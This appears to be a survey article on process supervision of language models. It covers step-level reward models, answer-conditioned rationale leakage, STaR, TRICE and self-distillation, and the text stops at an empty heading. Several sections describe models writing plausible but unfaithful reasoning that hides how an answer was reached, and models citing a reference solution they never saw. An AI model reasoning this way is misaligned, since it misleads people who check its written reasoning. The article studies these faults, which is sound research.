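# Rationale leakage and unfaithful chain-of-thought in process supervision of language models

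## Written reasoning, step labels and three ways they go wrong

Process supervision trains or evaluates a language model using feedback on each step of its written reasoning. Outcome supervision, which is simpler, uses feedback on the final answer only. Researchers have compared the two mainly on mathematics problems, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the steps.

Process supervision depends on the model writing down its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that sufficiently large models do this when the prompt contains a few worked examples, and defined a chain of thought as "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer". Present-day reasoning models write far more. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) counted hundreds to more than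 a thousand steps per response for one small model in its "thinking" mode. The term "rationale" is broader and covers any written explanation of, or argument for, an answer, by a person or a model. Datasets of problems usually include a gold answer, which is the one counted as correct, and some also include a reference solution, which works through the problem to that answer.

In a simple example problem, a shop reduces the price of an $80 jacket by 15% and then adds 10% tax, so the gold answer for the total is $74.80. A solution might calculate the discount ($12), the reduced price ($68), the tax ($6.80) and the total ($74.80). Outcome supervision compares only the total with the gold answer and gives one verdict, whereas process supervision gives a verdict on each of the four steps. If the solution had gone wrong at the tax, outcome supervision would have marked it wrong without locating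 the error. Process supervision would have marked the discount and the reduced price as right and the tax as wrong.

### From step scores to a solution score

People cannot mark every step that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict the marks. An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution reaches the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. The standard design, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call discriminative, takes the problem x and the steps so far, s₁ to sₜ, and outputs

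rₜ = σ(f(x, s₁, …, sₜ)),

where f is the network's raw score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training pushes rₜ towards 1 on steps with the label "correct" and towards 0 on the others.

A PRM can be used to choose among solutions. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N solutions to the same problem, and the one the PRM scores highest becomes the answer. This requires combining the step scores into a single score per solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied them, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. The main alternative is to take the minimum. Suppose a PRM gives the four jacket steps 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97. The product is about 0.56 and the minimum is 0.60, so the doubtful tax step largely determines the score under either rule. The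 rules differ more on long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each multiply to 0.67 and four such steps to 0.92, but the minimum is 0.98 in both cases. Lightman and colleagues noted that multiplying creates this slight bias against longer solutions but found that it made little difference. Selection by product solved 78.2% of their test problems and selection by minimum solved 77.6%.

The argument for using the minimum step score is that one error invalidates a proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for this "weakest link" reason, even though the arithmetic mean did slightly better in its experiments.

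Taking the product or minimum of step scores assumes that each score is the probability that its step is correct. But many PRMs are trained on Monte Carlo labels, which estimate a step's quality from how often completions sampled from that step reach the gold answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a PRM is closer to what reinforcement learning calls a value model, because it predicts success from the current step. Its predictions at successive steps depend on one another, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the last one already takes the whole solution into account. In the paper's tests, selecting solutions by the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a judging model.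 A score of 0.9 alone therefore doesn't show whether the step is probably correct or the solution will probably reach the right answer.

### Why developers adopted step feedback

In the first thorough comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that process supervision had no clear advantage in final-answer accuracy. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version learned to imitate full human-written solutions, which they counted as process supervision. Another started with five worked examples and then trained on its own attempts that reached the correct final answer. When each model took a majority vote over 96 attempts, the process version got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the outcome version 23.5%. When an outcome reward model (ORM) helped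 choose among the attempts, the errors fell to 14.8% and 16.6%. The outcome version achieved similar accuracy with one to four tokens (word fragments) of supervision per question, compared with hundreds for the imitated solutions.

However, when annotators read solutions with correct final answers, they found a mistake in the reasoning in 11.4% of the process version's and 19.8% of the outcome version's. When the ORM chose the solutions, the figures were 4.4% and 12.4%. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the 19.8% would be 7.9% if both annotators had to see the error and 31.7% if only one had to. In one example, the outcome-trained model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days and reached the correct answer, 12, using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

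Uesato and colleagues were also surprised to find that their ORM's predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels they had trained it on (77%). They guessed that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. They warned that the finding may hold only in domains like arithmetic, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

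OpenAI's result came about six months later, in May 2023, and was more favourable. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, used the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and trained their PRM on about 800,000 human step labels. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and had each method pick one. The conference version, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), reports that the PRM's choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM's for 72.4%, and the majority vote's for 69.6%. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics and science, with 100 samples per question, the PRM again scored highest at 72.9%, followed by the ORM at 63.8% and the majority vote at 61.3%.

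The two reward models had not trained on comparable data. The ORM's training set was about ten times larger, and the PRM's was heavily weighted towards solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on identical solutions, using their large PRM in place of human labellers, and process supervision again performed better. They attributed the difference from the DeepMind result to scale, arguing that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that the advantage appears as the number of step labels grows.

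OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), argues that step feedback improves accuracy and also trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome feedback may reward a bad process that happens to reach the right answer. The experiment did not test the second claim directly. It graded each selected solution by its final answer, so a solution like the one about the face masks would have counted as a success.

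These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured 95.2% on a standard set of 500 MATH problems for Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters. Step scores are still in use, however. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes learned reward models as a supplement to outcome checks, which are sparse, and Zheng and colleagues list re-ranking, guided search and reinforcement learning among the uses of PRMs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a PRM rewards steps that look plausible rather than valid ones, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

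### Four solutions with the right answer

A step that looks plausible can still be defective in how someone wrote it, what it states, or how it relates to the model's computation. The jacket problem shows each case.

| Chain | Written steps | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% of 80 is 12. 80 − 12 = 68. 10% of 68 is 6.80. 68 + 6.80 = 74.80. | None |
| B | The answer is 74.80. 80 − 74.80 = 5.20, so discount and tax together lower the price by 5.20. 80 − 5.20 = 74.80. | Leakage |
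| C | 15% of 80 is 14. 80 − 14 = 66. 10% of 88 is 8.80. 66 + 8.80 = 74.80. | Invalid steps |
| D | The same words as chain A, but the model had settled on 74.80 before writing them. | Unfaithfulness |

All four end in $74.80, so all four pass an answer check.

Chain B suffers from rationale leakage because it presupposes the answer. The 5.20 comes from the answer, and the 15% and the 10% never enter the calculation. A student who learned from chain B would not know how to start on a jacket at $90. Such text can easily arise when a developer shows a model the gold answer and asks for reasoning that reaches it. Reasoning produced this way is called answer-conditioned, as opposed to answer-blind reasoning, which comes from a model that sees only the problem. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*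 that a generator that can see the answer may justify it rather than derive it. But a writer who knows the answer can still produce the four lines of chain A. Wording alone can also leak the answer. For example, a rationale for a yes-or-no question that opens with "It is a common myth that" reveals the label before any argument begins.

Chain C contains invalid steps. A valid step is correct and follows from the problem and the steps before it. The discount is 2 dollars too large. The tax is also 2 dollars too large, because it is 10% of 88, the full price with tax already added. These errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. The subtraction and the final addition are sound given the lines above them, so a checker has to identify which steps are invalid. Invalid reasoning behind correct answers is not rare on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier,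 2025) cites a benchmark in which its rate reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems.

Whether a step checker accepts chain B depends on the criterion it applies. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from coherence (whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs) and utility (whether the step helps to reach the correct answer). Every statement in chain B is true, so a labeller who looks only for false statements will pass it. The opening line can be deduced from the problem, but a labeller who requires each line to follow directly from what is already written will reject that line.

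### Plausible and faithful explanations

A reader could find no defect in chain D. It has the same words as chain A, so any method that uses only the problem and the text must give both chains the same result. But in chain A the written steps produced the answer, while in chain D the model had already computed the answer before writing the steps, which had no effect on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the distinction behind this case in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's actual reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because it leads the judge to trust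 an inaccurate account of the program's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and someone who does not can only report whether it is convincing. They also reject comparison with human-provided gold labels, because these reflect people's ideas of what the model should have done. In process supervision, then, even perfect step labels are evidence about whether the reasoning is valid, not whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still distinguishes convincing explanations from faithful ones and treats faithfulness as graded.

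The strict conclusion is a problem for anyone who wants labelled examples of unfaithful reasoning. In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled over a thousand chains of thought. They judged 185 of the 790 chains with correct answers (23%) unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. Judged faithfulness clearly differed from correctness in these data. But the experts looked for visible signs in the text, such as skipped steps, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measures plausibility, and they would have passed a chain like D. More than half of the unfaithful cases were also "spurious reasoning chains", with gaps or contradictions in the logic, which is closer to the fault of chain C.

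Evidence for chain D has to come from the model itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer from its internal activations well before a monitor could identify it from the written reasoning, especially on easy questions.

The word "faithful" also causes some confusion. Lee and Hockenmaier report that in this literature it most often means logical consistency with the question and the earlier steps, but that other researchers use it to mean accuracy about the model's internal process. The same solutions can rank in opposite orders under the two meanings. Chain D is faithful in the first sense and chain C is not. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which is the second sense, chain D is unfaithful, while chain C may be an exact record of the errors that led the model to $74.80.

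## Writing solutions with and without sight of the answer

Training a model to reason in steps takes many worked solutions, and people write them slowly, so developers usually have a model write them. The usual method is rejection sampling. A teacher model writes several solutions to each problem, a program discards those that don't reach the gold answer, and the developer fine-tunes a student model on the rest. The teacher and student may start as the same model. These solutions are answer-blind because the gold answer is used only to filter them after they are written.

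The filter lets through solutions like chain C in the jacket example, where two errors cancel. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls these false positives and argues that a model training on its own solutions may seem to learn sound reasoning when it is only repeating flawed deductions. The recipe also yields nothing on problems the teacher never solves, though a student might learn most from those. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) drew 64 solutions per problem from Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, a US competition exam, and got no correct solution for about 13% of the hard problems.

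The common fix is to show the teacher the gold answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it. Prompts differ in how openly they do this. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) tells the model to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps" behind a given solution. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, ask for a first-person monologue that reads as a "genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery" and never hints at the answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RATIONALYST*, have a model extract short rationales from solved problems and tell it to leave the answers out. In the last two cases, the answer is still in the model's input even though the model is told to keep it out of the text.

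### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built this repair into a training loop:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples and then writes a rationale and an answer for every problem in the dataset.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the gold answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, the researchers add the gold answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. They keep it if it ends in the gold answer.
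4. They delete the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had reasoned unaided.
5. They fine-tune the original model on both sets of rationales and go back to step 1 with the result, until accuracy stops rising.

The hint can be as simple as the word "CORRECT" next to an answer option, such as "grocery cart" in a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rationalization. Without them, the loop stops improving the model because it gets no training signal from problems it cannot solve.

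They tested the loop on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, the model reached 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, while a version trained to answer directly reached 60.0%. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, rationalization raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%, and rationalized examples covered 0.5% of the training problems. In plain addition, one round of training with rationalization raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

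In the original work, the hints either helped or made little difference. The CommonsenseQA gain is hard to interpret because the run with hints also trained on more of the dataset (86.7% against 69.7%), and on five-option questions a guess passes the filter one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues noticed some poor rationales, including ones where the model asserted that the question implied the answer and gave no reason. They left open when and why rationalization improves learning.

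### Which rationales a model should train on

Probability theory offers a partial answer. Let x be the problem, y the gold answer and z a rationale. The model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over all the rationales it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | z, x).

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, train the model to maximise the logarithm of this quantity. The gradient, which is the direction in which training should move the model's parameters, works out as

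∇ log p(y | x) = E[∇ log p(z | x)], with z drawn from p(z | x, y).

The model should therefore imitate rationales from the posterior p(z | x, y). If the text of a rationale determines the answer, for example by ending with "the answer is 74.80", then by Bayes' rule the posterior equals p(z | x) / p(y | x) for rationales that reach the gold answer and zero for all others. Rejection sampling draws from this posterior exactly, because it samples rationales from the model without showing it the answer and discards those that reach a wrong answer.

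A model with the gold answer in its prompt samples from a distribution that differs from the posterior and depends on the prompt's wording. If the model solves the jacket problem half the time, chain B, which opened with "The answer is 74.80", is at most twice as likely under the posterior as under blind sampling. When the prompt shows the answer, the increase has no such limit, and a very rare opening could become the usual one.

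TRICE, a method from Phan and colleagues, uses hinted rationales only as a fallback. It stores one rationale per problem, and the first may come from a prompt that includes the answer. In each round, the model writes new rationales for a batch of problems without seeing the answers. Each new rationale replaces the stored one only if it is correct. The model then trains on the correct rationales in the store. A problem that the model solves a tenth of the time gets a new rationale about once in ten attempts, and the first success replaces any hinted rationale.

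TRICE also corrects STaR's bias against hard problems. STaR roughly maximises p(y | x) rather than its logarithm, which multiplies each problem's gradient by p(y | x). Relative to a problem the model solves 90% of the time, one it solves 5% of the time therefore counts for an eighteenth as much as it would under the logarithm. Finally, TRICE learns from failures by subtracting β∇ log p(z̃ | x) from the gradient, where z̃ is the new attempt and β is the model's estimated success rate. This leaves the average gradient unchanged but can reduce noise. When the attempt is right, the update is multiplied by 1 − β. When it is wrong, the update makes that attempt less likely.

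With Google's PaLM 2-M, TRICE reached 74.7% on GSM8K and STaR reached 53.5%. Averaged over 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, TRICE reached 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. These runs don't isolate the effect of the hints, because STaR also samples less varied rationales and trains on the same ones for many steps. Phan and colleagues list STaR's use of hinted rationales as a minor difference between the two methods. Plain rejection sampling with four attempts per problem did better than TRICE on GSM8K (77.9%) but worse on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks (64.6%).

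In one failed variant, they trained a guide that sees the gold answer as a hint and writes rationales for it. The guide learned to write what the blind model would have written, including its mistakes, and then add the correct answer at the end. The divergence between the guide's and the blind model's distributions was about 0.61 nats before the final-answer section and about 42.5 nats within it. A filter that checks only the final answer accepts such a solution even when its reasoning supports a different answer.

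### The same problems, with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of answer-conditioning. They had Qwen3-8B write two solutions to each mathematics problem under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the gold answer and asked for a reasoning trace that arrives at it. They kept the first correct solution under each prompt and used only the 935 problems with a correct solution under both. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of solutions, with the same recipe and without the gold answer in the training inputs.

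| Test | Answer-blind (%) | Answer-conditioned (%) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, olympiad problems from 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva, graduate-level science | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| GSM8K, grade-school problems | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |

These figures are means of three training runs, and rounding causes slight mismatches. On MATH-500, there was no penalty on the easiest of the five levels, but the penalty was 21.4 and 18.9 points on the two hardest. Qwen3-8B had scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on its own blind solutions did not measurably improve that score, and training on answer-conditioned ones made it much worse.

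The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter than their blind counterparts. To test whether this had taught the student to think too briefly, Lee and colleagues cut the blind chains to the length of their counterparts, kept the correct answers, and trained again. The student scored 95.0%, which rules out length as the cause.

At test time, the student trained on the shorter, answer-conditioned chains wrote solutions about 29% longer than the blind student's. It gave no answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. On problems where both gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

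### Stating the answer early

Lee and colleagues looked for a visible trace of answer-conditioning and settled on where the answer first appears. For a chain c, pos(c) is the relative position of the first mention of the gold answer, from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a set of chains C is the share in which this mention falls in the first fifth:

AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2],

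where 1[…] counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The rate was 47.4% for the answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% for the blind ones. An early answer is thus no proof of leakage in a single chain, since a model can solve an easy problem quickly and spend the rest of the chain checking. The students acquired the habit too. On test problems, with no answer in view, the answer-conditioned student stated its own final answer early in 48.7% of its chains and the blind student in 36.5%.

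The next experiment kept the gold answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. Asking for reasoning that reaches the answer lowered students' MATH-500 scores by 16.2 points, as before. Asking the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end lowered them by 4.3. Two more neutral instructions, which Lee and colleagues label "final-check" and "out-of-band", lowered them by 1.3 and 0.7. Most of the loss therefore came from asking the model to argue towards the answer rather than from showing it the answer. The two smallest drops may be slight underestimates, because those students trained under a different memory setting. One blind student under that setting scored 96.2%, and measured against that score the drops would be nearer to two points.

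The researchers also split the answer-conditioned chains by where the answer first appeared and trained a separate student on each part. The student trained on the 438 chains with an early answer scored 64.2%, and the one trained on the other 497 scored 86.2%. Early answers are more common on some problems than on others, but this explains little of the gap, because students trained on blind chains for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%. After adjusting for that 0.8-point difference, training on the early-answer chains lowered the score by 21.2 points more than training on the others in this run, and by 16.9 points more on average over three runs.

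A further test deleted the line that first stated the gold answer from each early chain, typically 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the remaining text scored 88.8%, closing 83% of the 29.8-point gap between the early chains and their blind counterparts. This fits somewhat poorly with the paper's description of such chains as rationalizing backward from the answer, because if the whole argument ran backward, removing one line should not have closed most of the gap. The result fits better with a narrower account, in which the student learns to state an answer before it has one and then has trouble recovering.

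### Other models and other tasks

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight reasoning models from four families. They measured how much showing each model the answer raised its answer-first rate, which requires sampling the model's output but no training. This rise had a correlation of 0.96 with the later accuracy loss. At the low end, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed no rise and lost 1.2 points of accuracy. Near the high end, Qwen3-1.7B showed a rise of 26.2 points and lost 29.8. Before training Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron-8B, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points, and they then observed a loss of 17.6.

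The correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. For six of them, the result comes from a single training run, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. The researchers also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise. Both of its students, including the blind one, fell below 5% accuracy and exceeded the token limit, so the comparison was uninformative.

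The damage also occurred when one model learned from another's chains. Chains by Nemotron and by GLM-Z1-9B lowered a Qwen3-8B student's score by 14.8 and 10.2 points. When a much smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, learned from Qwen3-8B, the average drop was 6.9 points, but the three runs gave drops of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0, so the size of the effect there is very uncertain.

All of these comparisons use problems that the teacher could solve blind, where developers would not need hints. Lee and colleagues therefore also imitated STaR, taking the correct blind chains and adding hinted chains only for the problems that blind sampling had failed to solve. The Qwen3-8B student scored 91.2% with the hinted chains and 95.2% without them, a difference of 4.0 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 1.5 points lower with them. The DeepSeek model had more room to improve, and in the main comparison its accuracy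 rose from 79.6% to 82.4% with answer-conditioned chains and to 89.7% with blind ones. Whether answer-conditioned chains harm a student or just help it less than blind chains do depends on how good the student already is.

In programming tasks, a reference solution takes the place of the gold answer. One student model learned from chains of thought written with access to the reference solution, and another from chains written without it. Every program in both training sets passed its tests, but the first student scored 58.8% on the MBPP+ benchmark and the second scored 68.3%. About 13% of the chains written with access to the solution reproduced a fragment of it in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 1.3% of the chains written without it.

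There was no clear penalty on multiple-choice tests. The blind and answer-conditioned students scored 37.6% and 40.2% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 54.8% and 54.0% on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Lee and colleagues explain that these tasks ask the model to select an option, not to write a derivation. However, these were the same students that had trained on mathematics. The result shows that bad mathematical chains did not spoil their multiple-choice answers, but it does not show how training on answer-conditioned rationales for multiple-choice questions would affect them. The CommonsenseQA gain in STaR is more direct evidence, and it suggests that such rationales can help.

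Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, still recommend showing the label to the rationale writer for classification tasks such as paraphrase detection. Their annotators gave higher ratings to rationales written with the label visible. Such ratings measure plausibility. The wording of a rationale may also give the label away, and a classifier that reads only the rationale can detect this.

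### A mismatch between training and use

Lee and colleagues attribute the penalty to the student not having the answer when it later solves new problems. It then has to search for the answer, sampling from P(chain | question). Answer-conditioned chains come from P(chain | question, answer) and require no search because the answer is already known. A student that imitates them learns a distribution it cannot reproduce without the answer. Researchers call such training data off-policy because it comes from a different distribution than the model's own behaviour in use.

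Read literally, P(chain | question, answer) is the posterior. Rejection sampling also draws from it, so the blind student had trained on chains conditioned on the answer in the mathematical sense, without harm. The harm comes from using a prompt to approximate the posterior, because the prompt can favour text that the blind model would seldom write. This reading also explains why, in the instruction experiment, the penalty shrank as the instruction stopped pushing the model towards the answer.

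Other work supports the claim that a teacher that sees the answer tends to justify it. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) studies teachers that score a student's tokens while seeing the solution. When it replaced the gold answer with a random wrong one, the teacher reached the wrong answer four to five times as often as a teacher that relied on a learned prompt instead.

### Methods that profit from the answer

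Lin and colleagues argue the opposite case and offer a proof. They define the utility s(z) of a rationale as the probability that the model gives the gold answer after it. If μ is the average utility under blind sampling, the average under the posterior is

μ + Var(s)/μ,

which is never lower than μ. Suppose half of a model's rationales have a utility of 0.9 and half 0.1. Blind sampling then averages 0.5 and the posterior 0.82.

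The proof is correct, but it does not justify using the prompt, because it applies to the exact posterior, which the prompt only approximates. Also, utility measures how strongly a text leads to the gold answer, so a rationale that opens by stating that answer could score close to 1.

RAVR has three safeguards. It rewards an answer-conditioned rationale only if it scores above the average for rationales written without the answer, penalises divergence from how the model reasons without the answer, and keeps training the model on the question alone. Removing the question-only training hurt most in mathematics, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the same mismatch between training and use. With Qwen3-1.7B, RAVR beat the best competing method by 3.3 points on general multiple-choice tests after training on general questions, and by 1.1 points on mathematics after training on mathematics.

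HEAL is harder to reconcile with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues first let the teacher attempt a problem without seeing the answer. If the attempt fails, they find the sharpest rise in the teacher's uncertainty within the first third of the text, keep everything up to that point, and only then give the hint. A filter then discards the fifth of the answer-conditioned chains with the strongest signs of steps that the teacher rates as unlikely but after which the gold answer is suddenly near certain. The student, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, is trained on the chains written without the answer first and the repaired ones last.

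This student averaged 58.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for a student that learned from a similar number of purely blind attempts. Without the filter, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.0% to 42.1%, still above the blind student's 34.2%.

The results probably differ because HEAL's student was weak, scoring 19.2% on AIME 2024 before training, and gained problems that blind sampling had not solved. Qwen3-8B had much less to gain from its rescued problems. The order of training also contributed, since mixing all the chains lowered the HEAL student's score to 43.3%. Zhang and colleagues concede that plausible but invalid rationalizations may remain after filtering.

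In-Token Rationality Optimization, or InTRO, avoids the problem by never letting a model with the answer write the chain. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Token Rationality Optimization*, start from the same gradient as TRICE. The model writes four rationales per problem blind, and a program keeps the correct ones. At each position in a kept rationale, the blind model proposes five candidate tokens, including the one actually written. The same model then reads the text with the gold answer in its prompt and assigns its own probability to each candidate. The weight of candidate zₜ is the ratio

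wₜ = π(zₜ | x ⊕ y, z₁…zₜ₋₁) / π(zₜ | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁),

where π is the model's probability and x ⊕ y is the problem with the answer attached. Training strengthens candidates in proportion to this weight, which the researchers cap at 200. For illustration, suppose that after "15% of 80 is" the blind model gives "12" a probability of 0.60 and "14" a probability of 0.20, and that with $74.80 in view it gives them 0.90 and 0.02. The weights are then 1.5 and 0.1, so the update strongly favours the right discount.

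Across six mathematics benchmarks, InTRO raised Qwen3-4B's score from 32.9% to 39.6%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares sampled solutions by their final answers, reached 36.2%, and a refined form of rejection sampling reached 36.5%. InTRO's weighting needs more than one candidate token at each position. With only one, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 22.7% to 20.1%, but with five it rose to 24.9%.

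In a toy setting, Zhu and colleagues also measured a divergence of about 2.3 over whole chains between the prompted model and the posterior, which they regard as substantial agreement. But because this divergence is averaged over posterior chains, it is a weak test of what the prompted model would write. If half of the prompted model's chains opened with the answer and the other half matched the posterior perfectly, the divergence would be only log 2, or about 0.69. InTRO can tolerate this because it uses the prompted model only to weigh tokens generated by the blind model.

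### Choosing how to write the solutions

For mathematics and code, the first choice is to have the teacher write solutions without seeing the answer, wherever it can solve the problem. The gold answer can still be used to filter solutions or, as in InTRO, to weight tokens. Extra sampling has limited returns, however. In the HEAL experiments, increasing the number of attempts on the hardest problems from 30 to as many as 260 raised the student's average only from 49.3% to 51.1%.

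If the remaining problems are worth including, the next option is to show the model the answer but instruct it to derive the solution first and state the answer at the end. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, the "final-check" and "out-of-band" instructions lost even less than this one. Before training, a developer can compare the answer-first rate in a small sample with the rate in blind chains.

Filtering out early statements of the answer ranks last and suits chains that already exist. A student trained only on chains that state the answer late scored 86.2%. Deleting the early statement from the other chains, instead of discarding them, gave 88.8%, and the derive-first instruction gave 90.7%. A filter on position will also miss chains whose writer follows an instruction to conceal the answer and steers towards it without mentioning it.

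## Token-by-token teaching by a model that sees the solution

Fine-tuning on answer-conditioned solutions can lower accuracy because the student copies text that it would seldom write without the answer. On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) avoids this mismatch by having the student write all the text itself. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method for mathematics. Each training step works as follows:

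1. The student reads only the problem and writes a solution.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the problem, the reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem using its own approach.
3. The teacher then processes the student's solution and, at each position, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes nothing itself.
4. The student's weights change so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

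The student gets feedback at every token, even when its final answer is wrong, and the developer needs no step labels and no PRM.

Let x be the problem, R the reference solution and z₁, …, z_T the student's tokens. At position t, the student's distribution is pₜ = π(· | x, z₁…zₜ₋₁) and the teacher's is qₜ = π₀(· | x, R, z₁…zₜ₋₁), where π₀ is the frozen original model. The loss for one solution is

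L = (1/T) Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ), with KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_v q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

and training minimises its average over problems. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

### One position in the jacket problem

Suppose the student has written "80 − 12 = 68," and the vocabulary has only three words. "So" leads to the tax calculation, "but" leads to a check of the discount, and "matching" begins the phrase "matching the reference solution." The probabilities are invented.

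| Next word | Student p | Teacher q | q log(q/p) | q − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.230 | +0.20 |
| but | 0.38 | 0.10 | −0.134 | −0.28 |
| matching | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.161 | +0.08 |

The divergence at this position is the sum of the fourth column, about 0.258. Robert and Qader (2026) derive the direction of the update in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, their review of the method. The gradient for a word's raw score is proportional to p − q, so a training step raises the scores of "so" and "matching" and lowers the score of "but".

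The rise of "matching" is leakage, because the word makes sense only with the solution in the prompt, and the student has no solution to match. The fall of "but" is a second side effect. The solution already confirms 68, so the teacher gives a check little probability, although the student may need one.

Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words such as "wait" and "maybe" produced much larger divergences than mathematical words and dominated training, so they capped each word's term in the sum. With a cap of 0.05, for example, the terms for "so" and "matching" would become constants and stop affecting the update.

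### Appeals to a solution that is not there

Leakage can take the form of explicit mentions of the reference solution. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows an OPSD-trained model's output on a question about a sample mean. The model had only the question in its input, but it wrote "Given that the reference solution uses 9 values" and later noted that the reference solution contradicted its calculation.

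Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is More Privileged Information Better?*, counted explicit appeals to an unseen solution, answer key or hint. At the end of OPSD training, these appeared in 3.0% of solutions to training problems and 2.2% of solutions to held-out problems, even though the researchers had capped the loss terms. The count misses any shortcut that the student takes without mentioning a source. *DemoPSD* (2026) defines leakage more broadly: it occurs if the solution still helps to predict the next token, given the problem and the text so far. In that case, the student learns shortcuts that depend on the answer.

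A student without the solution cannot fully match a teacher whose probabilities depend on it. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, prove that if the teacher's context varies, the student distribution with the lowest expected KL loss is the average of the teacher's distributions. This may explain why students still refer to a solution after training. Different solutions favour different numbers and methods, which partly cancel in the average, but any solution in the prompt makes the teacher more likely to mention one.

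### Similar accuracy with fewer generated tokens

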